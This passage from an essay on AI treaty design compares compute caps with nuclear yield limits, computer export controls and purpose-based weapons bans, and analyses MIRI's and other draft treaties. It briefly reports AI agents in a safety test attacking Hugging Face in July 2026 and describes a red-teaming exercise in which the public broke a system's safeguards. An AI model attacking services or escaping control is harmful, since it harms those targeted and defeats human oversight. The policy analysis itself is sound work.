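Here *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock around the test site. The rock at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmitted shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on American tests overestimated Soviet yields. An error of 0.35 in *a* multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, which would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the treaty entered into force with much stricter verification rules. Better instruments could settle this dispute because both sides agreed on what they were measuring.

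The number worked less well as a limit on what nuclear weapons could do. Analysts often compare how well warheads can destroy buried missile silos by using

*Y*^(2/3) / CEP²,

where *Y* is the yield and CEP is the radius within which half of the warheads land. Halving that radius quadruples the result, which is as good as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Missiles became far more accurate after 1974, so a warhead within the limit could threaten targets that had once required a much larger one. Designers could also test a bigger warhead at reduced yield and calculate the rest.

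### Speed limits for exported computers

The closest precedent for the AI compute threshold is a set of limits on the speed of computers that companies could export without a licence. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which aimed to keep advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc. CoCom ended in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser group of about forty states that set a common control list by consensus but make their own licensing decisions.

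Officials worried about fast computers because engineers can use them to design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and later in weighted teraflops (WT). The American export limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 a decade later (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). In the table, the limits from 1996 to 2002 applied to countries such as Russia and China, and those from December 2005 are from the Wassenaar Arrangement.

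| Announced or agreed | Limit | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | First entry in the series |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and more uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Wider reform of computer export controls |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones | Rapid change in the computer industry |
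| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Computers of 26,000 MTOPS would soon be on wide sale |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard for the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | A popular server could reach this speed with Intel's new Itanium chip |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | New formula, and clusters of ordinary computers in China |
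| 2009 to 2015 | 12.5 WT, after several rises | Periodic updates |
| December 2021 | 70 WT, up from 29 | New business servers were about to pass 29 WT |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the ten years to 2002, doubling every year on average. A computer of a given speed remained just as useful for weapons work. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter plane on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000. These desktops were fast enough for designing a fighter plane, but so many people owned one that controlling their export would have been pointless.

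GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), an audit for the US Congress, reports that officials expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the export limit at 28,000. The law required the President to report on every potential military use of computers up to the new limit. An earlier study for the government had identified 172 such uses, 47 of which ran on computers between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. The President's report covered 22 of the 172.

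Buyers could also get around the limit by linking slower computers together. By 1999, clusters built from off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the United States set the following year. A cap on total training compute avoids this problem because inspectors would add up the work of every machine in a training run. Developers could still spread a run across many sites to make it harder to find.

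Governments updated these limits often, but not always quickly. Wassenaar's members agreed one rise in December 2009, but the President did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls on such goods. The rise to 70 WT took fifteen months to take effect in the United States. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that member states expected that rise to leave enough room for a few years' growth.

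These changes are weaker evidence than they seem that states can keep a number up to date, because each one loosened the controls, as computer companies wanted. Even then the allies didn't always agree. When the United States raised the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and would go only to 1,500. Parties to an AI ban would have to tighten their limits, against the wishes of companies.

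### A better formula with a new gap

The unit of measurement went out of date as well as the number. According to the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the MTOPS formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors had learned to do very quickly for sound and video, so it could overstate a computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also did not adequately distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for military work. People had suggested alternatives since 1999, such as counting processors or measuring memory speed, but these were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

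In December 2005 Wassenaar's members adopted a formula that counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. If a vector computer and an ordinary one each perform a trillion of these calculations a second, the vector computer scores 0.9 weighted teraflops (WT) and the ordinary one 0.3, so a limit of 0.75 WT covers only the vector computer.

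The new formula suited nuclear simulations, but it left out calculations on numbers stored in fewer bits, which did not matter much in 2005. AI developers later found that such numbers are accurate enough for training neural networks. The A100 chip's 312 trillion operations a second are on 16-bit numbers. It performs fewer than 20 trillion a second on 64-bit numbers, so the formula misses most of what makes an AI chip useful.

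In October 2022 the United States wrote a separate export rule for AI chips. It restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of the A100 with slower data exchange. Like the *Ryūjō*, it fell just outside a definition. The American government dropped the data-exchange test a year later.

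### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It defined such a defence mainly by function, as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers or other inventions might replace these parts, so they added a statement that the two countries would discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles".

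In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, which came to include work on lasers in space. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based defences. But in October 1985 the administration argued that this ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, because otherwise the statement about other physical principles would have been unnecessary. On this "broad" reading, the United States could develop and test a space laser and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

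Supporters of the "narrow" reading replied that the word "currently" made the list of parts an example, so the ban covered any space-based system that did the same job. They said the separate statement applied to the small number of defences the treaty allowed at fixed sites on land, and stopped either side from using new technology at those sites without agreement.

The administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but said its research would stay within the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn examined the records of the negotiations and of the Senate's approval and rejected the broad reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

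The negotiators had foreseen lasers, but they left room for argument about which rules applied until the parties agreed on new ones. An AI treaty that promised to "discuss" systems not based on neural networks would leave room for the same dispute. Drafters could avoid it by stating that the ban covers such systems until the parties decide otherwise.

The parties also had trouble with the word "strategic", which the treaty did not define. By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the Gulf War, and Russia worried that these might stop long-range missiles too. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that used numerical limits to separate the two kinds of defence. They barred tests of the shorter-range defences against target missiles that flew faster than 5 kilometres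 a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. A system tested within these limits was legal if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second. The agreements did not settle the status of systems with faster interceptors.

Inspectors can observe a target's speed, but that speed is only a proxy for what the defence could do in a war. A system tested only against slow targets might still hit some faster ones, much as an AI system may have abilities that its tests did not measure. The 1997 numbers had no chance to go out of date, because the US Senate never voted on the agreements and the United States left the treaty in 2002. According to Finke, President Bush's reasons for leaving were the threat from terrorists and "rogue" states and the political changes since the Soviet collapse.

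### The general-purpose criterion

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons define what they ban mainly by purpose, an approach called the general-purpose criterion, so drafters need not list new items. Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers all microbial and other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. Because the article refers to quantities, investigators can check the amount held as well as what the owner says it is for. A cancer laboratory may have a good reason to keep a few milligrams of the poison ricin, but it would have great difficulty justifying a hundred kilograms.

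In 1973, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, scientists showed how to transfer genes from one organism to another. The parties did not have to amend the text, because they agreed at review conferences that Article I covered genetic engineering (1986), the results of genome studies (1996), and artificially created or altered agents (2006). Under the law of treaties, such statements can count as later agreements on what a treaty means.

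The criterion works the same way in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chlorine is on none of its schedules, because industry uses large amounts of it, but it still counted as a chemical weapon when forces dropped it on Syrian towns.

Bans defined by purpose have lasted very well, but states have found it hard to prove another state's purpose. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, partly inside civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The convention still has no inspectorate. Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, while Russia makes the same charge about American work at laboratories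 in Ukraine. Nobody in these disputes claims that new science has made the definition obsolete.

States may also disagree about which purposes a treaty permits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding an audience hostage, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the exemption covered such chemicals. In December 2021 the parties finally voted that police may not use them as aerosols.

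American officials had a similar problem with computers. From 1996 they set a stricter speed limit on computers sold to military buyers in Russia and China than on those sold to civilian buyers there. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at a nuclear weapons centre. A congressional committee found that it was hard to verify how buyers in China used their computers, because the line between private and state-owned companies was blurred. The United States dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

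The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as digging canals, but a peaceful explosion can also serve to test a weapon. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited individual peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests, so the limit did not depend on an explosion's purpose.

### The ban on blinding lasers

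In October 1995 states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. The definition does not depend on a laser's power, wavelength or construction, so later advances in laser technology have not affected it.

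The protocol does include a number. It counts vision loss as seriously disabling when sight is worse than 20/200, which means a person must be closer than 20 feet to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet. This number is as durable as the kiloton because it describes the injury rather than the machine that causes it.

States agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had widely deployed them. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing another, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. Armed forces gave up little, because they could keep lasers that measure distances or dazzle people temporarily. The protocol also exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of a legitimate military use of lasers. This makes violations hard to prove, since a dazzler strong enough to blind somebody at close range is legal if its makers did not design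 it to do that.

The case supports banning a purpose early, before companies and armies depend on it. It is too late to do that for general-purpose AI, which has hundreds of millions of users, but perhaps not for some specialised military uses.

### Whether compute is more like yield or computer speed

Compute, like explosive yield, has a fixed unit, so a FLOP in 2035 will be the same as a FLOP today. A training run, like a nuclear test, is a distinct event that inspectors can try to measure. They may well disagree about how to count its compute, as seismologists did about the yield of Soviet tests, but better methods could narrow such disagreements.

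In most other ways, compute is closer to computer speed than to nuclear yield. A nuclear explosion destroys things by releasing energy, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP harms nobody by itself. The danger depends on the model's capability, which rises for the same amount of compute as training methods improve. Yield limits had a mild version of this problem, because more accurate missiles made small warheads more useful. But engineers took decades to improve missile accuracy, while AI developers could use up a tenfold safety margin in a compute limit within two years.

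Fast computers became cheaper, as compute does now, and export officials responded by raising their limit on computer speed. That made sense for a policy meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, because American computers were getting faster too. A ban on dangerous AI is meant to prevent the danger regardless of which country is ahead, so its parties could not raise a limit just because computing had become cheaper.

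A cap on training compute could be much more effective at first than the export limits on fast computers ever were, although it might lose its effect faster. Scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, so limiting fast computers could slow weapons development but not prevent it. By contrast, nobody has yet built a leading AI model without a very large training run.

Finke also treats a compute limit as a proxy for risk and suggests that states might one day restrict capabilities directly, such as the ability to replicate autonomously. That would come closer to limiting the danger itself, as the kiloton limit did, but nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

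### Whether general-purpose AI has a purpose that a ban could name

A general-purpose criterion for AI might read: "No Party shall develop or keep an AI model except for permitted purposes, and only of a type and size consistent with those purposes." This clause would cover models of any size and would not become obsolete when training methods changed.

An AI model's "type and size" would indicate much less about its purpose than the "types and quantities" of germs and toxins do. A hundred kilograms of ricin has no peaceful use, but the largest AI model in the world has many, because companies sell such models to write software and answer customers' questions. The same copy of a model can help one user plan a vaccine trial and another plan an attack. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which relied on intended purpose, ran into the same difficulty.

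A purpose ban could still work for AI systems with a narrow use. If a company trains a model mainly on the genomes of dangerous viruses and rewards it for making them more infectious, inspectors can infer the purpose from the training data and the reward. The EU's 2026 ban on systems designed to produce intimate imagery is an example of such a ban. States can also forbid people to use any model, however general, for a named purpose such as making biological weapons. Both kinds of ban target people who want to do harm.

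Bans on a purpose do not deal well with loss of control, because people rarely intend it. A developer that accidentally builds a system it cannot shut down has a permitted purpose throughout. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a safety test, which almost any list of permitted purposes would include.

Drafters could respond by permitting only models built for named tasks, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. A developer would then have to show why a task needed a general model. Companies would answer that using one general model for thousands of jobs costs less than building a separate model for each. They would probably be right, and the parties would have to decide whether lower cost was a good enough reason to allow a general model.

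A more specific purpose might be easier to ban. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies openly say they want to build AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A treaty could ban developing AI for that purpose, and at present a government could prove the purpose by quoting the company. But once the treaty was in force, a company could describe the same training run as work on a better office assistant, and inspectors would have to judge it by its compute, code and test results.

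## How proposed AI agreements deal with a changing target

A ban on trying to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is weak if a company can escape it by describing the same training run differently. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, addresses this with a legal presumption. Its drafters also expected the technology to keep changing, and their notes call ASI "a moving target." The treaty combines a definition that should never go out of date with numbers that officials can change quickly. It would also restrict research so that officials have to change the numbers less often.

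### A definition by effect, and a presumption

The draft defines AI very broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues adapted the wording from a US Senate whistleblower protection bill. They concede that it may be too broad, since it should exclude spellcheckers but might not. They accept that risk because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to race ahead with another kind of AI.

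The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition describes an effect, it would cover a neural network or something nobody has invented yet. But inspectors could not apply it, because a conclusive test would require a catastrophe. Even a partial test needs a finished system, and the draft is meant to stop such systems before anyone trains them.

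If a developer breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption means inspectors rarely have to apply the definition. They only have to measure the training run, without proving what the developer intended.

The presumption does not help with developers who stay within the limits. The draft forbids superintelligence "by any means", so a smaller training run could still breach the treaty. But a government would have to prove the breach from the company's statements or from tests, perhaps after the system already existed. As training methods improve, developers can do more of the dangerous work below the limits, so in practice the definition protects people only while the limits are right.

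### Three limits and a list of permitted techniques

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²². It also limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications.

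The third limit would prohibit some large modifications. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it then used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning, that stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the limit. Smaller modifications would remain legal, though some of them improve a model a great deal.

The draft counts the compute used in every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It uses the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers. A student model's total does not include the compute that went into its teacher model or into generating synthetic data.

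The treaty's list of permitted techniques, maintained by its Coalition Technical Body, could close part of that gap. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list. Before a run starts, the developer must submit the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. If the body left distillation off the list, developers could not lawfully use more than 10²² FLOP to train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and inspectors could look for those outputs in the training data.

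The European Commission's 2021 draft also listed techniques, but these were the ones the law would regulate, so a new technique was unregulated until somebody added it. The MIRI draft forbids a new technique until somebody approves it. If the MIRI list becomes outdated, it therefore blocks harmless methods rather than letting dangerous ones through. It is also more likely to be corrected, because a company waiting for approval will complain, while one using a loophole will keep quiet. Runs below 10²² FLOP are exempt from the list.

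### Thirty days, then a veto

The draft's limits can be changed much faster than those in any of the older treaties. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval.

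The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to list the Novichoks. Under the MIRI draft, the limit could fall the day after a researcher published a training method that needs much less compute. The procedure would be most useful against runs already under way, which developers would have to stop. It would do less about planned runs, because a company that expected the United States or China to reject the lower limit could wait a month and then start.

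Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the treaty. It does make it hard to raise the limit above 10²⁴ FLOP. But an unchanged limit also becomes looser as training methods improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A government that wanted a weaker treaty could therefore get one just by vetoing each reduction.

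The two governments on the Council could also amend the treaty's main text by agreeing between themselves, while the other parties could only make recommendations. The drafters kept the Council small so that it could decide quickly, but they expect that other powerful states may join, and each new member would also have a veto. A party that disliked an amendment could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

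Another version of the draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributes these powers differently. Under its Article XIV, the treaty organisation's staff can change definitions with the support of a majority of the Executive Council, so no single member can stop a limit from being lowered. The main text is much harder to change. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and it passes only if no party votes against it. If the Council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

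The majority rule is better for keeping a number up to date, but a veto may be needed to get the United States and China to join. Both versions also call for a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may have to be shorter.

### Sixteen chips

Even if the Council approved every reduction on the day the Director-General proposed it, the treaty would have trouble finding small clusters. The draft requires states to move any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

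An H100 running at full speed performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. To reach the treaty's limit they need

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is 731 days, or two years. (Chips rarely run at full speed, but sixteen H100s working at half speed on 8-bit numbers would take just as long.) A two-year run is slow enough that inspectors can probably leave such clusters alone. But if training efficiency triples every year, then after two years the same capability takes a ninth of the compute, and the sixteen chips can reach it in about 81 days.

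| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Time on sixteen H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days | 144 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 day | 16 days |

After two years, the parties could lower the compute limit to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This would make the 81-day run illegal, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips. For the run to still take two years, the parties would also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters from sixteen chips to about five after one year and about two after two. After three years, that limit would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor everyone who owned an H100.

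The drafters know that their cluster limit is provisional. In a note to *Article II* of the web version, they describe it as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, and "likely still safe for some time yet".

Barnett (2026), one of the MIRI draft's authors, argues in *The Closing Window* that lowering thresholds eventually stops working. The parties can respond to better training methods in monitored data centres by lowering the threshold, but this does not help inspectors find anyone training models elsewhere. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

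How soon sixteen H100s could train a dangerous model depends on where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues believe that 10²⁴ FLOP is below the dangerous level for 2025 methods. If the danger begins at a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, sixteen H100s would now need 200 years to reach it. If efficiency triples every year, they could reach it with an 81-day training run in a little over six years. If efficiency instead grows sixtyfold a year, the rate MIRI's team estimated for catching up with existing models, an 81-day run would be enough in about 20 months.

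The argument also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler expect better defences to offset some of the efficiency gains, but Scher and colleagues doubt this will be enough. They expect AI to help create at least one technology, possibly a biological weapon, that is cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. If they are wrong, governments could eventually let people train today's most worrying models at home, and small clusters would matter much less.

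Barnett adds that a treaty that limits training could become useless after a single failure. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a user needs only a few to run it. Once someone trains a dangerous model, no government can prove to the others that it has deleted every copy, since the weights of even the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. The parties would then have to control what people do with small clusters, even if they had set the training limit correctly. Nobody knows in advance which model would be dangerous, so Barnett recommends acting early.

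### Slowing the technology down

If the parties cannot keep lowering the limits indefinitely, they can try to slow the progress that makes the limits outdated. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. The restrictions would also cover research into better AI chips and ways of training a model across many small clusters. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

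A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research. They would have to stop prohibited research and prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it.

If the restrictions worked, they would delay shorter runs by many years. In the sixteen-chip example, if efficiency triples annually, the run that first takes two years would take 81 days after two years of progress. If the restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.1, reaching 81 days would take 23 years. A less effective ban that reduced the factor to 1.5 would delay the 81-day run by only three or four years compared with no ban.

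Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden improvements. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An equally large improvement today would shorten the sixteen chips' two-year run to about 100 days. The Director-General's emergency powers are meant for such advances, but they would help only if officials knew about them.

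The parties would also have to define restricted research, which is harder than counting FLOP. The MIRI paper covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", which researchers may be unable to judge until they have done the work. Article VIII of the web version is easier to apply but much broader. It covers any improvement in the efficiency of the methods behind leading models, and all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". Read literally, the second category includes a student's logic-based timetabling program. The technical body could revise the categories, but in the MIRI paper the same veto applies to these revisions as to changes in the compute limits.

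The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they expect the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI even if they do little harm outside it. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

Inspectors would enforce the restrictions by watching people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Officials could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in their organisations. There is some precedent in nuclear policy. Under a 1946 law, the United States treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen.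 After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped to keep its weapons scientists in peaceful work. But AI expertise is already spread across private companies in many countries. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical training.

Inspectors would probably notice a big project with hundreds of experts and thousands of chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. Barnett lists further weaknesses. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of their military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research programmes too, and even a government with no such programme would need a way to prove it. Restrictions on human researchers would also help much less once AI systems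 could do the research themselves, which companies are racing to achieve.

Barnett still thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He helped write the draft, so his view is not independent support for it. But the sixteen-chip arithmetic supports a similar conclusion, if efficiency is tripling every year and the danger begins near the treaty's limit. Barnett also considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. Restrictions would therefore achieve more the earlier they began.

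### Annual reviews, audits and protocols

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a simpler ban two years before the MIRI team's. It would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they use. The draft describes these thresholds as imperfect proxies and says that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

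The parties to Miotti's draft treaty would meet at least once a year to review the limits. If they acted each time, a limit would drift by only about a factor of three between meetings. But the draft has no voting rule for these decisions, and it gives the power to adjust the limits to an international agency. The parties would have to negotiate the creation of that agency after the treaty took effect, which might take years.

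Miotti's draft also has a problem with its unit, because it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers were already doing most of their training on 16-bit numbers in 2023, so a literal reading would exclude most of the compute the cap was meant to limit. The MIRI draft's counting rule avoids this problem. Miotti's cap is stricter in that it bans possessing or using a system above the limit as well as building one. By mid-2025 it would have covered the 50 to 100 existing models that the MIRI draft lets people keep using.

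In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional" treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold would lead to oversight rather than an automatic ban. Auditors would examine the model, its developer's security and how the company is run. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold would serve much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, so a somewhat outdated number would do less damage than it would in a ban. But the auditors would depend on tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests can also go out of date.

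José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two scholars of international law, have examined a framework convention on AI, in which states first agree on general duties and institutions, then add protocols with specific rules. A later protocol can introduce a new definition without reopening the original treaty. The ozone agreements worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added them two and a half years later. With a similar delay for AI, no ban would be in force during that time, and if AI efficiency tripled annually, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold. A protocol also normally binds only the states that ratify it. Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid that includes some specific obligations from the start, where states already agree.

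### Leaving the details to a technical body

One organiser of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would leave operational details out of the treaty. Governments would agree on the prohibition, and a technical body would decide how to test compliance and revise the tests as the science improved. On this view, the threshold can be arbitrary as long as there is one. Regulators also chose the probability of disaster on which safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft are based, and could have chosen one ten times higher or lower.

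Critics in an online discussion of the call objected that it named no specific threshold and that its vagueness would cause confusion and conflict later. This objection is serious for a treaty because governments would sign a ban without knowing which systems it covered, and would only start negotiating that in earnest when the technical body met to write its first test. A government that lost that negotiation could say it had never agreed to the result.

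The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because regulators can check an aircraft's predicted failure rate against the record of millions of flights. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, so experts could disagree about a model's risk by a factor of a thousand and have no way to settle the disagreement.

A technical body would have an easier job if the treaty gave it a starting point. Scher and colleagues put their best guesses in the text, although they expect a real agreement might put such details elsewhere. They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaving these arrangements until later was easier for nuclear weapons because governments already knew what a nuclear weapon was. For AI, states could approve an initial limit and a set of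 tests when they signed, and let the technical body revise them within agreed bounds.

### When to relax the limits

The parties may also want to raise a limit, for instance if researchers learn how to build more powerful AI safely. Finke calls the test for doing so a "relaxation condition". None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which range from naval limits to the Paris climate agreement, specified exactly what would cause the whole treaty to end.

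Finke grades possible conditions for ending a treaty partly on how accurately they reflect the risk and how easily states can verify them. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with advanced AI is a more accurate guide but harder to verify. Governments could count harmful incidents instead, but somebody who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause one on purpose. A few years without incidents under tight limits would also not prove that AI would be safe without those limits.

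Finke describes an experiment that shows how easily a relaxation condition could mislead. Researchers built safeguards into an AI system and paid testers to try to get harmful output from it. The testers spent a total of 3,000 hours, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result as proof of safety, its parties would have raised the limit too early.

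Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing its restrictions. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives the experts time to learn, but an unchanged compute limit would not stay equally strict during that time. Finke acknowledges that a cap on compute alone would not stop AI from improving.

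The two proposals also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so its limits would stay in force. The MIRI proposal suggests lifting them only after conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

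Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants the parties to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.
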